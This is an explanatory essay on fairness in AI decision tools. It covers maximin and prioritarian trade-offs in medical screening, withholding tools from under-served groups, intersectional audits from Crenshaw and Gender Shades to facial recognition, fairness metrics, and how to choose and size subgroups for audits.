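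When a hospital can treat everyone who would benefit, it can use whichever model is best for each group. This also raises the overall score, which is a weighted average of the groups' scores. Helping the worst-off group can conflict with raising the average when the hospital cannot treat everyone who would benefit. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues studied this conflict using lung cancer scans. They divided 480,488 people into fifths by neighbourhood deprivation, capped scans at 3 per cent of the population, and tried different thresholds for the most deprived fifth and for everyone else.

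Moving from the thresholds that were best overall to those that were best for the most deprived fifth lowered the overall score by 0.8 per 10,000 and raised the most deprived fifth's score by 4.2. If the fifths are equal in size, the other four lost about 2 each on average, so the total losses were roughly twice the gain. Under maximin, that trade is acceptable because the most deprived fifth had the lowest score. A prioritarian would accept it if they gave that group's benefits a little more than double weight.

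These scores cover one disease at a time. Asian patients were the worst-off group for diabetes, but another group might be worst off for lung cancer or depression. A hospital that applied maximin to each disease separately could run into the aggregation problem that Franke described.

### Withholding a tool from people it serves badly

Developers sometimes have too little data on a group to make a tool work for it. In *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024) compare delaying such a tool until it works for everyone, releasing it to everyone immediately, and releasing it only to the groups it works for.

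Vandersluis and Savulescu's easier case is a University of Cambridge program that predicts how breast cancer will develop under different treatments. The researchers built it from the records of almost a million women and left men out. Only about one breast cancer patient in a hundred is a man, and the disease behaves differently in men. Vandersluis and Savulescu think leaving men out was right because men are no worse off than before, a version built on so few male patients might have misled men, and waiting would have denied women an urgent benefit.

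Melanoma in people with dark skin is a harder case, also rare and short of data. In 2021 Google released DermAssist, a skin app, in Europe. The published version of its model was trained on 16,530 cases, of which 46 showed the darkest of the six skin types doctors distinguish. Google collected more data before the launch, but nobody has published figures on how well the app works in practice.

If the app helps light-skinned users but does dark-skinned users more harm than good, Vandersluis and Savulescu would offer it only to light-skinned users for now. The company would have to be open about the exclusion and quickly collect the missing data, and the excluded patients would have to get easier access to human doctors. If the app is merely less accurate for dark-skinned users but still sends more of them to a specialist in time, Vandersluis and Savulescu would offer it to everyone, with honest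 figures on its accuracy for each group.

One objection to releasing the skin app is that dark-skinned patients, who already do worse partly because of past injustice, would have to wait while a better-off group moves further ahead. Vandersluis and Savulescu accept that these patients have priority but, following Derek Parfit, deny that this priority is absolute. They also argue that anyone who would delay the app has to explain why women should not likewise have to wait for men, including Black men, who get breast cancer more often than white men.

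Their position doesn't depend on Parfit's argument if the excluded patients really are no worse off than before. Maximin then ranks release and non-release equally, and leximin favours release, since someone gains and nobody loses. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (2026) gives some support to the idea that exclusion can be harmless. In that analysis, AI models were more accurate than clinicians in the country or city where developers had built them (82.9 per cent against 77.3), but not elsewhere (74.1 per cent against 76.3). A patient loses little by seeing a doctor if the tool would do no better.

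But the tool can affect people who never use it. Suppose a skin clinic is already seeing as many patients as it can, 100 a week, and the app sends it another 50 light-skinned users a week, most of them with harmless moles. The queue then grows by 50 a week, and everyone waits longer, including dark-skinned patients whose melanomas doctors already tend to find late. The app has made these patients worse off even though they were not allowed to use it. Unless they get easier access to doctors, the claim that nobody loses may be false.

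Vandersluis and Savulescu acknowledge that companies have less reason to collect diverse data if they may sell a version for the majority and promise the rest later. They want regulators to check that a company has a scientific reason for excluding a group and that it keeps to its timetable. They doubt that Google, one of the richest companies in the world, could claim to lack the money. They limit their argument to rare conditions and say that different questions arise for common ones such as diabetes, which affects darker-skinned people more and offers plenty of chances to collect data.

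If a company had released the British diabetes model only for white patients, because they made up 94 per cent of the data, white patients would have gained 7 per 10,000, while Black patients would have missed a gain of 25 per 10,000 and Asian patients a gain of 55.

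## Are the worst-off an intersectional subgroup?

The British diabetes figures give one score for all Asian patients, rich and poor, men and women. If a model served poor Asian women much worse than other Asian patients, you couldn't tell from that score. Some researchers therefore look for the worst-off among intersectional subgroups, which are groups of people who share a combination of attributes. They trace the idea to a lawsuit against a car factory.

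### The Black women at General Motors

In January 1974, during a recession, General Motors cut the workforce at its St. Louis plant from 8,561 to 6,378. Its union agreement required it to dismiss the most recently hired workers first. *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, traces the effect on Black women to the plant's earlier hiring. Before 1970 the plant had employed white women to make car seats, but the only Black woman there was a janitor. The company then hired 154 Black women in four years. The layoffs removed about a quarter of all workers and every Black woman except the janitor.

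Five of the women sued on behalf of Black women, arguing that the seniority rule prolonged the effects of past discrimination. A district court had rejected the case in 1976. People often summarise its reasoning in one line, that the company had hired Black men and white women and so could not have discriminated against Black women. The court actually treated the claims separately:

- It dismissed the sex claim, partly because the company had hired women before the Civil Rights Act took effect, although those women were white.
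- It accepted that the women might have a good race claim, but wanted them to join another race case against the same company.
- It refused to let them combine the two, fearing new protected groups "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

The judge in the other race case would not take them, so the court dismissed the whole suit. The appeal court did not fully agree with this reasoning, and it revived the race claim. It upheld the rest of the dismissal because the Supreme Court had just ruled that the Act protects ordinary seniority systems even if they prolong older discrimination.

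In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), the American legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw argued that the district court had defined sex discrimination by what happens to white women and race discrimination by what happens to Black men, so the law protected a Black woman only as far as her experience matched one or the other. She compared discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where a car from any direction, or several at once, can hit someone standing in the middle. She also pointed out that white men who complain of "reverse discrimination" are combining race and sex too, since they usually can't show that the employer mistreated white women or Black men, yet she found no court that had turned them away for that reason.

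Crenshaw acknowledged that other courts had accepted Black women's claims of combined race and sex discrimination, but these claims brought other difficulties. When a Black woman named Moore sued Hughes Helicopters over promotions, the court would not let her represent all women because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. She then had to prove her case with figures for Black women alone. There were so few of them that two more promotions would have produced the expected number of supervisors, and the court decided that this shortfall did not prove discrimination.

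Crenshaw imagined a basement full of disadvantaged people standing on one another's shoulders, with those who have every disadvantage at the bottom. The people upstairs open a hatch, but only for those kept out by a single disadvantage. She proposed helping the people at the bottom first, and predicted that people with only one disadvantage would gain as well.

Crenshaw's argument sounds like Rawls's difference principle, but that principle gives the worst-off priority whether or not anyone else gains. Her prediction that helping the worst-off will also help others is plausible for a policy like the seniority rule at General Motors, since scrapping it would also have protected white women and Black men who had joined late. It is less plausible when places are scarce. In the invented hospital, for example, Model 3 finds many more patients in the small subgroup but slightly fewer in every other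 group.

Crenshaw also wanted politics to centre on people's "life chances and life situations". That is close to the societal framing, which looks at people's overall position. Most fairness measures in papers that cite her instead use the subgroup framing, which looks at how one program scores each intersectional subgroup.

### Equal by sex and equal by race

A model can treat men and women equally, and Black and white patients equally, and still fail one combination of sex and race badly. Suppose the hospital tests a model on 2,000 patients who need the care programme.

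| Patients in need | Number | Found by the model | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 100 | 65 | 0.65 |
| Black men | 100 | 95 | 0.95 |
| White women | 900 | 735 | 0.82 |
| White men | 900 | 705 | 0.78 |
| All women | 1,000 | 800 | 0.80 |
| All men | 1,000 | 800 | 0.80 |
| All Black patients | 200 | 160 | 0.80 |
| All white patients | 1,800 | 1,440 | 0.80 |

An auditor who compared the sexes and then the races would find no difference. In the comparison by race, the model's good results for Black men offset its poor results for Black women, and in the comparison by sex, its good results for white women do the same. The computer scientist Michael Kearns and his colleagues named this pattern "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018, after the practice of drawing voting districts to favor one party.

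Results from real models seldom balance this evenly. More often, comparing groups by one attribute shows a gap but misleads people about who is worse off.

### Gender Shades and later audits

The best-known example is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru 2018), which reports 2017 tests of three companies' programs for labelling a face as male or female. The tests used photographs of 1,270 members of African and European parliaments, with a much more even mix of sex and skin colour than earlier collections had. The table shows the percentage of faces each program mislabelled.

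| Program | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Darker-skinned women made up 21 per cent of the people in the photographs but accounted for between 61 and 72 per cent of the errors. Face++, a Chinese program, got 16.5 per cent of darker faces wrong and 4.7 per cent of lighter ones, but comparing by skin colour alone hides a large difference between men and women. Nearly all of its errors on darker faces were about women, and it was slightly more accurate on darker-skinned men than on any other group.

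*Gender Shades* found the same pattern when it repeated the comparison using only the South African photographs, which were as sharp as the European ones and showed both darker- and lighter-skinned politicians. Photographs from the African parliaments were often of lower quality than the European ones, which could have explained the gap. In the South African photographs, Microsoft's program misclassified only darker-skinned women.

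These are old results for old software, and a program that guesses someone's sex wrongly usually does little harm. A false match is more serious when police search a database for a suspect's face, because it can lead officers to an innocent person. The American standards agency NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 companies in 2019, according to the trade news site ID Tech Wire. In searches of a whole database, African American women were more likely than other groups to get a false match.

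The gap can depend on the match threshold the police choose. Face recognition software scores how alike two faces are and reports a match if the score passes the threshold. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the live system used by London's Metropolitan Police in 2023 and found no statistically significant differences by race, age or sex at a threshold of 0.6 or above, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge.

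A different British system did much worse. The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025) reports that the government accepted the laboratory's findings about the software police use to search the Police National Database. According to a second news report, collected in the AI Incident Database, the software at a low threshold returned false matches in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. The rate was particularly high for Black women. The Home Office said it had since bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias.

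The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had not known about the problem. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner said it was disappointing that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

### The worst-case ratio

An auditor with many subgroups needs some way to summarise them. Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021), in *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, proposed dividing the lowest score by the highest:

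worst-case ratio = lowest subgroup score ÷ highest subgroup score

A ratio of 1 means that every subgroup has the same score. In the hospital's test the ratio is 0.65 ÷ 0.95, or 0.68, but it would be 1 if the auditor compared only the sexes or only the races. A US employment guideline treats a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' pass rates as a warning sign.

Ghosh and colleagues applied the ratio to a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam, and looked at how often it wrongly predicted failure. It made this mistake less often for women (0.6 per cent) than for men (1.7 per cent), but more often for Black women (3.9 per cent) than for white men (1.5 per cent). Black men had the highest rate, at 6.5 per cent, and Asian women had the lowest, at 0.24 per cent, which gives a ratio of about 0.04. Black women did better than Black men, so having more disadvantages in society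 did not mean a worse result from the model.

The ratio depends heavily on whether the auditor counts successes or failures. The law school model correctly predicted success for 93.5 per cent of the Black men who passed and 99.8 per cent of the Asian women who passed, a ratio of 0.94. It wrongly predicted failure for the other 6.5 per cent and 0.2 per cent, a ratio of about 0.03. In the hospital, the ratio is 0.68 for patients found and 0.14 for patients missed.

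Ghosh and colleagues describe their measure as in the vein of Rawls's principle of distributive justice. It does pick out the lowest group, but it compares that group with the highest, which the difference principle does not do. Suppose the hospital's model got worse for Black men and found only 80 of them instead of 95. The ratio would rise from 0.68 to 0.80 although nobody had gained, and maximin would not count that as an improvement.

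### Differential fairness

James Foulds and his colleagues developed a measure that avoids the choice between successes and failures by checking both. They borrowed the idea from differential privacy, a technique which guarantees that adding one person's data to a database barely changes what anyone can learn from it. As Islam, Keya and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Fairness*, define it, a system has differential fairness at level ε if, for every outcome *y* and every pair of subgroups *i* and *j*,

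e^(−ε) ≤ P(*y* | subgroup *i*) ÷ P(*y* | subgroup *j*) ≤ e^ε

P(*y* | subgroup *i*) is the chance that a member of subgroup *i* gets outcome *y*, and e is about 2.718. When ε is 0, every subgroup has the same chance of every outcome, and a larger ε allows larger differences.

Among hospital patients in need, the model is 1.46 times as likely to find a Black man as a Black woman, and seven times as likely to miss a Black woman as a Black man. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 0.38 and 1.95, and the model's ε is the larger of the two. For comparison, a ratio of 0.8 corresponds to an ε of 0.22.

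This measure has the advantage of limiting how much more one subgroup can benefit than another. If ε is 0.2, no subgroup's average benefit from the decisions can be more than 1.22 times any other's, whatever value each outcome has, as long as none is negative. The measure also prevents gerrymandering. Women as a whole are a mixture of the subgroups of women, so any limit on the ratio between subgroups also applies to the ratio between men and women.

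These guarantees cover only the program's output. Islam and colleagues warn that the guarantees no longer hold if a judge reads a risk score and then makes the decision herself, though an auditor can measure the judge and the program together. They also accept the criticism that equal rates may not be enough to undo oppression, and call parity a starting point. Like the worst-case ratio, ε would fall if the hospital served Black men worse.

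### Subgroup fairness and the weight of numbers

Kearns and colleagues wanted to check a vast number of subgroups at once, including ones that nobody had thought to name. They multiplied each subgroup's difference from the average by its share of the population:

violation = share of people in the subgroup × difference between the subgroup's rate and the overall rate

A model has subgroup fairness if no subgroup's violation exceeds a chosen limit. Black women make up 5 per cent of the hospital's patients in need, and the model's sensitivity for them is 0.15 below the average, so their violation is 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075. White men make up 45 per cent, and the model's sensitivity for them is only about 0.017 below the average, so their violation is also 0.0075. In both cases the model finds 15 fewer patients than it would at the average rate, and the violation is the same even though one group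 has 100 patients in need and the other has 900.

Suppose the hospital can pay for one of two improvements. One finds 15 more patients who are Black women, the other finds 15 more who are white men, and neither changes anything else.

| Measure | Now | 15 more Black women | 15 more white men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest sensitivity | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Worst-case ratio | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Differential fairness (ε) | 1.95 | 1.47 | 1.95 |
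| Largest violation of subgroup fairness | 0.0075 | 0.0109 | 0.0079 |

Maximin, the worst-case ratio and differential fairness all favour helping Black women, but subgroup fairness favours helping white men. Finding more Black women raises the overall average, which leaves white men further below it, and subgroup fairness gives that gap more weight because white men are a large group. Under subgroup fairness, finding 15 more Black women would make the hospital less fair than leaving the model alone.

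A model can also stay within the measure's limit while failing a very small group completely. With a limit of 0.005, it could miss every member of a subgroup of 12 patients out of 2,000. The subgroup's share of patients is 0.006 and its gap below the average is at most about 0.8, so their product is about 0.0048.

Still, the weighting has a good statistical reason. A model that finds 80 per cent of all patients will find five or fewer in a group of ten about 3 per cent of the time by chance. An auditor who checked hundreds of such groups would find several that looked badly served but weren't.

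The moral case for giving small groups less weight is weaker, though it has some force. Someone who cares about total harm has no reason to mind which group 15 missed patients come from. A prioritarian could agree, provided that the patients are equally badly off. But the model has a 35 per cent chance of missing a Black woman in need, compared with 22 per cent for a white man. Rawls compared prospects like these, and his rule does not give a class a weaker claim for having few members. Anyone who gives priority to the worst-off should probably use a group's size to judge how far to trust its score, not how much its members matter.

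Rawls wanted to compare only a few broad positions, so he would not have endorsed treating every small subgroup as a candidate for the worst-off. A separate difficulty is deciding how small a group can be before its score means nothing.

### Correcting one attribute at a time, or combinations

Checking combinations takes little effort once the data exist. Whether developers should also correct a model for each combination depends on how much better this works than correcting for race and sex separately. In 2024 a team in Boston compared the two approaches on models that predict which emergency department patients will need a hospital bed, so that staff can start looking for one earlier. The data covered 160,016 visits to a general hospital and 22,222 to a children's hospital.

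The team tried two kinds of correction. One adjusts a finished model's risk scores until they match the actual admission rate in each group. If the model gives a group of patients a 30 per cent chance of admission and doctors admit 40 per cent of them, the scores are 10 points too low. The other changes the training to lower the highest rate of missed admissions in any group while keeping the model's overall accuracy. This is a version of maximin, and the team chose it partly because it does not reward making a model worse for the groups it already works well for.

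For each method, the team compared models that used race and ethnicity alone, gender alone, both separately, or every combination of them. They judged every model by its errors in the combined groups. The table shows how much the first method reduced the error in the risk scores, compared with no correction.

| Hospital | Race and gender separately | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| General | 10.6% | 21.2% |
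| Children's | 22.7% | 27.2% |

Correcting for combinations of race and gender doubled the improvement at the general hospital but added much less at the children's hospital. With the second method, it reduced missed admissions in the subgroups by 11 per cent at the general hospital and 6.4 per cent at the children's. At the general hospital, the rate of missed admissions was only 3.5 per cent lower than with separate corrections for race and gender. If the original model missed 20 of every 100 patients who needed a bed, an 11 per cent reduction would bring that down to about 18.

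These gains came with little loss of overall accuracy. AUC stayed at 0.85 at the general hospital and went from 0.88 to 0.87 at the children's. The smallest subgroup at the general hospital, American Indian and Alaska Native men, still benefited, though it made up only 0.11 per cent of visits, or roughly 176. But the team left out any subgroup with less than 0.1 per cent of visits and did not consider income, so the results don't show whether the poorest patients gained.

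The evidence since then is mixed. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* suggests that improving the worst group's results can especially help intersectional subgroups, but finds that it does not reliably narrow the gaps between groups. Gaps in error rates shrank in some of the experiments it covers, but parity did not improve in others. Persistent gaps are a weak objection under the difference principle, because a gap can stay the same while everyone does better. Some developers still correct one attribute at a time, as Kurian and colleagues did in 2026 for medical images.

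How often combinations matter also depends on factors outside the model. *Seeking evidence of intersectional effects in emergency hospital readmissions of adults* examined 10.8 million admissions to English hospitals between 2016 and 2019, about 17 per cent of which led to an unplanned return within 30 days. The researchers chose ten pairings of sex, ethnicity and deprivation that theory linked to particular advantage or disadvantage, and tested whether each changed the risk of readmission by more or less than its two parts would predict. They found evidence of this for only two.

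A subgroup can be the worst-off even if the combination of its traits adds no risk of its own, so that result does not undermine the intersectional answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that 15 per cent of patients who are neither poor nor in a certain minority return within 30 days, that poverty adds 3 percentage points and that belonging to the minority adds 2. If the two simply add up, 20 per cent of poor minority patients return, the highest rate. One scheme for poor patients and another for the minority would together address both added risks. Separate remedies would have failed at General Motors. The plant had hired white women before 1970, so a remedy modelled on their experience would have done nothing for the Black women it had kept out.

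## How finely should people be divided into subgroups?

Dividing workers by both race and sex exposed what had happened to Black women at General Motors. An auditor could also divide them by age, income, disability and religion, and each division might reveal people who are worse off. Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that each added attribute multiplies the number of groups and leaves fewer people in each, until the scores mean very little, but that leaving an attribute out may hide people whom a model serves badly.

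Each yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups, so *n* attributes make 2ⁿ groups. Attributes with more values, such as ethnicity, increase the number faster. Himmelreich and colleagues give a European example with 2,592 subgroups.

### Ten patients in each group

Suppose the hospital records ten yes-or-no attributes for 10,000 patients. These make 1,024 groups, with about ten patients in each if the groups are equal in size. Suppose also that the model has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong about any patient, whatever their group. An auditor who counts the errors in each group will still see large differences by chance.

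| Errors among ten patients | Chance for any one group | Expected number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.9% | 357 |
| 1 | 38.7% | 397 |
| 2 | 19.4% | 198 |
| 3 | 5.7% | 59 |
| 4 or more | 1.28% | 13 |

In 13 groups the error rate appears to be at least 40 per cent, four times the true rate, while the model appears to make no errors in 357 others. There is about an 80 per cent chance that at least one group has five or more errors. A manager who gives priority to the worst group would spend the hospital's money on a group whose high error rate was due to chance. The spending would seem to work, because the group's error rate would probably fall to about 10 per cent in the next test whatever the hospital did.

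Groups that the model serves badly are hard to tell from groups whose high error counts are due to chance. Suppose the true error rate is 40 per cent in ten of the groups and 10 per cent in the rest. About six of the ten will show four or more errors, but so will about 13 of the others, so two in three of the groups that look worst served are false alarms. The other four badly served groups will look no worse than dozens of groups with a true error rate of 10 per cent.

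The problem is worse for sensitivity. If one patient in five needs the care programme, a group of ten contains about two who do, and with only two, measured sensitivity can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent.

Real groups are also very unequal in size. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) used a test set of 5,000 patients with diabetes. Of the 2,689 women, 620 were over 80, and only six of those were Hispanic. Dividing the patients by sex, age and ethnicity gave 32 groups, of which eight had fewer than ten patients and nearly half had fewer than 25.

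*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports that the gaps between subgroups widen as researchers add attributes. That is a reason to look at more combinations of attributes, but some widening will happen by chance. In the invented hospital, the gap between the best and worst groups would usually be at least 50 points, even though the true gap is zero.

### What the statistical remedies cost small groups

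The simplest remedy is to ignore any group below a minimum size. An auditor needs about 140 people in a group to estimate an error rate of around 10 per cent to within five percentage points. The hospital's 10,000 patients are enough for about 70 groups of that size, so it could divide them by six yes-or-no attributes but not seven. Checking all 1,024 groups would take more than 140,000 patients.

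Groups below the minimum then drop out of the audit. Herlihy and colleagues note that analysts usually either exclude such groups or merge them into a category like "other". If "other" contains six Hispanic women over 80 and eight young Asian men, its average score describes neither group. Some groups are small in the records because their members seldom see a doctor, like the villagers Model 1 missed, so a minimum size can exclude the people an auditor most needs to find. Himmelreich and colleagues make a related objection to the subgroup fairness measure from Kearns and colleagues, arguing that its weighting by size sets a weaker standard for small groups.

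They would rather ask whether the model is good enough for each group, a standard they call minimal justice. They allow for uncertainty with confidence bounds, the lowest and highest true error rates reasonably compatible with the test results. An "optimist" accepts the model for a group unless the results show that it falls short, while a "pessimist" accepts it only if the results show that it is good enough. The table uses 95 per cent confidence bounds and assumes that the hospital tolerates error rates of up to 20 per cent.

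| Errors in the test | Plausible true error rate | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% | Accepts | Rejects |
| 4 of 10 | 12 to 74% | Accepts | Rejects |
| 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% | Rejects | Rejects |
| 150 of 1,000 | 13 to 17% | Accepts | Accepts |

Under the optimist's test, the lack of evidence puts small groups at risk, because the model can be wrong about half of a group of ten and still pass. Under the pessimist's test, the model can't pass for any group with fewer than 17 patients, even if it makes no mistakes about them. If a hospital with groups that small required a model to pass this test for every group, it would never use any model, including one that would have helped those groups.

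Which test is better depends on what happens to a group that fails. If its members lose access to the tool, the pessimist's test may deprive them of care. If the hospital instead tests more patients from that group and asks doctors to check the model's decisions in the meantime, the pessimist's test protects them with modest drawbacks.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) objects that Himmelreich and colleagues rely on formulas meant for large samples. The usual formula is badly wrong for small ones. If a model makes no errors among ten patients, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, as if the auditor could be certain that the model never fails. (The table above uses an exact calculation.) The 2025 paper proposes a method based on Bayesian estimates for very small groups.

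Herlihy and colleagues propose pooling information across related groups. To estimate the error rate for Hispanic women over 80, for example, they also use results for other women over 80 and for other Hispanic patients. On the diabetes records and a set of speech recordings, this gave considerably more accurate estimates than scoring each group separately, especially for the smallest groups.

A simplified version shows what pooling does:

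estimate = *w* × the group's own rate + (1 − *w*) × the rate in related groups

Here *w* is the weight on the group's own results, and it grows with *n*, the number of people tested. Suppose *w* is *n* ÷ (*n* + 40). If a group of ten has an error rate of 40 per cent and related groups have a rate of 10 per cent, *w* is 0.2 and the estimate is 16 per cent. With 400 people and the same rates, the estimate is 37 per cent.

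An estimate of 16 per cent is much closer to the truth than 40 per cent for the 13 unlucky groups, but it is far too low for a group that the model really does fail 40 per cent of the time. Pooling works when a group resembles related groups, and Crenshaw complained that courts assumed this about Black women. Someone who predicted the layoffs at General Motors from what happened to white women and Black men would have expected most Black women to keep their jobs. Herlihy and colleagues let a group differ from related groups when the evidence is strong enough, but six patients can hardly provide that evidence.

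A hospital could use pooled estimates to choose which groups to study further, then test more people from those groups. Testing 140 patients from each of ten groups takes 1,400 patients, not 140,000. If the hospital has only six Hispanic women over 80, it would have to combine its records with those of other hospitals.

### Which groups should count?

None of these methods determines which attributes to use. A group has to be defined by something other than the model's mistakes. If any group an auditor can find in the data counted, the patients whom a model misses would be a group with a sensitivity of zero, and maximin would again give the same rank to every model that misses anyone.

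That still leaves arbitrary groups, such as left-handed patients born in March. Kearns and his colleagues considered only groups that are large enough, and simple enough in structure, for a computer to check reliably. In *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, the philosopher Youjin Kong (2022) objected that this limit is also arbitrary. People may be scarce in a dataset because of the same disadvantages an auditor is looking for, and she sees no reason to protect only groups that are easy to analyze statistically.

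Kong gives the example of hiring software that learns from the careers of a company's past employees. The software favours Asian men who hold work visas and went to East Coast universities over Asian men who are citizens and went to West Coast universities. Someone has to decide whether the second group is a victim of discrimination or of coincidence, because the scores alone don't show which.

### Groups that the law leaves out

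Auditors can take a list of subgroups from anti-discrimination law. The list is public and short enough to use, and lawmakers are accountable for it. But in many countries it leaves out class, and Kong points out that the idea of protecting people from discrimination over sexual orientation or gender identity is fairly new. An auditor who followed the law a few decades ago would have ignored those last two characteristics.

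In *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in medical AI published between 2020 and 2024 to examine how researchers choose groups.

| Kind of group | Share of studies | Most common examples |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 90% | Sex (67%), race or ethnicity (64%), age (36%) |
| Socio-economic | 19% | Insurance (8%), income (7%), education (7%) |
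| Clinical | 14% | Disease status (4%) |
| Hospital or equipment | 5% | Hospital location (3%) |

None of the 73 studies compared disabled patients with others, although disability is a protected attribute in many countries. Researchers may use whichever attributes their data already contain.

Mahamadou and colleagues then interviewed 28 patients, clinicians and developers about three AI tools at Stanford's hospitals. The first predicts when a repeat laboratory test is unnecessary. Clinicians worried about patients on blood thinners, chemotherapy or dialysis, whose results can change quickly. The second is used to detect a rare thickening of the heart muscle from electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. A developer warned that a system trained mostly on other people can misclassify a healthy young Black athlete's recording as showing disease. The third predicts which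 patients will return to hospital within 30 days, so that staff can help them with the move home. Patients and staff named people with little English, unstable housing or no insurance as relevant subgroups.

The interviews produced 11 groups, and a check limited to legally protected attributes would miss most of them. Limited English did not appear in any of the 73 studies. Yet a patient who cannot read the instructions on her medicine may be readmitted to hospital as a result, and a model without language data cannot account for this.

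Most of these were worries rather than measured failures, and they came from one hospital system. However, a developer reported that earlier versions of the readmission tool had worked worse for frail patients and for those with diabetes, mental illness or weak immune systems. Mahamadou and colleagues cite stronger evidence from elsewhere, a 2025 evaluation of a breast screening system that American regulators had cleared for use. The system performed equally well across race, ethnicity and age, but worse for some types of image and tumour.

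Many of the 11 groups are made up of sick or poor people, so the exercise supports defining the worst-off by health and income at least as much as by intersectional subgroup. But the young Black athletes are as good an example of an intersectional subgroup as any in Crenshaw's work.

### Attributes or oppression?

Another proposal is to count groups that are socially salient, meaning that membership affects how other people treat someone in many areas of life. Race and sex qualify, but birth month does not. This seems a good test of who needs protection from discrimination, but it is a poor way to identify the people a medical model might fail. For example, a model might fail patients who take blood thinners, even though few people would treat them differently for it.

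Kong thinks that comparing combinations of attributes misunderstands intersectionality. In her view, Black women are oppressed because racism and sexism work together in the institutions they deal with, not because they have the attributes "Black" and "woman". Her example is Crenshaw's research on domestic violence, in which many women of colour could not leave violent partners because of poverty, lack of child care, discrimination by employers, and services available only in English. Sorting the women into finer categories and giving each category an equal share of the existing services would have removed none of these obstacles.

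At an airport body scanner, the operator presses a button for "male" or "female", and the machine raises an alarm if the passenger's body differs from its model for that sex. Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary design scholar, described setting off the alarm whichever button the operator pressed. An auditor could compare false alarms for every combination of race and recorded sex and still miss this problem, because the system has no category for nonbinary passengers. The auditor would have to notice the missing category before calculating its error rate.

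Kong also denies that equal rates are always fair. She imagines a philosophy department that receives applications from 30 white men and three Black women. At an equal admission rate of one in three, the department would admit ten men and one woman. Black people made up 13.4 per cent of the American population but earned only 1.1 per cent of the country's philosophy doctorates in a 2018 survey. Kong would consider admitting two or all three of the women to help correct this imbalance.

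That argument also counts against applying maximin to admission rates. With 11 places for 33 applicants, the lower of the two groups' admission rates is highest when both are one in three, so maximin gives the same answer as parity. The societal framing could justify Kong's answer if the three women were worse off overall, but people who apply for doctorates are rarely the poorest in society. As with the mortgage applicants, the better Rawlsian case for admitting more of the women rests on fair equality of opportunity.

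Kong distinguishes weak fairness, removing bias from an algorithm, from strong fairness, using algorithms to challenge oppression. Courts use programs that predict reoffending when deciding whom to detain, and she asks how these programs would change if they were meant to help people stay out of prison. She expects some researchers to reply that this is beyond their job. She agrees that computer scientists cannot end oppression alone, but thinks they should work with the people their systems affect, including prisoners and social workers.

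In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) found that few AI researchers had taken up this wider idea. They read 30 AI fairness papers on intersectionality and noted which of six themes from social science each touched on. All but one considered the complexity of people's identities, usually by comparing many groups. Only 53 per cent discussed power. The share was 64 per cent among papers that cited scholarship on intersectionality and 25 per cent among those that did not. One paper combined ethnicity and marital status into a single variable and presented this as its treatment of intersectional fairness.

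The scoring was generous, since a paper needed to address only one question under a theme to count. It also depended on the reviewers' judgement, and 19 of the papers may have had only one reviewer.

Ovalle and colleagues also criticise researchers who take their list of groups from the law. They cite legal scholars who argue that anti-discrimination law looks for a guilty person and overlooks the conditions people live in. They suggest it is odd to cite Crenshaw and then adopt the legal categories she criticised.

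There are good replies to these criticisms if they are taken as reasons to stop comparing subgroups. Without tests like those in *Gender Shades*, companies could have gone on selling software that misclassified a third of darker-skinned women. Kong calls equalising subgroups a step forward, and Ovalle and colleagues say that they do not reject subgroup fairness outright. They argue that a gap in scores should lead researchers to ask what caused it, which is useful advice even for someone interested only in the scores. If a model misses illness in Black women because their doctors recorded fewer of their symptoms, changing the model's threshold will help less than improving the records.

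A hospital's list of subgroups would also leave out patients on blood thinners if it were based only on oppression. Oppression is a reason to think that a group has suffered an injustice and that society owes it a remedy, but a hospital owes its patients competent care whether or not they have been oppressed.

A workable rule might be to check a group if someone can explain, before seeing the scores, why the model might fail its members or why a failure would hurt them more than it would hurt others. The explanation could come from the law, the history of discrimination, medicine or the patients themselves. This rule also reduces false alarms. If the hospital tests 20 groups of ten people that it named in advance, it should expect about 0.26 false alarms (groups with four or more errors by chance), compared with 13 if it tests all 1,024 groups.

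A list of groups chosen in advance will miss any that nobody thought of. A hospital can look for these by searching every combination of patient characteristics, as long as it treats what it finds as a guess and checks it on new patients before acting.

### Does division end at the individual?

Kong argues that anyone who wants fairness between all subgroups must either stop dividing at an arbitrary point or go on until each group contains one person. Thirty yes-or-no attributes make more than a billion groups, about three for every person in the United States. Dividing down to single people would also mean treating all individuals alike, which would no longer protect women of colour in particular.

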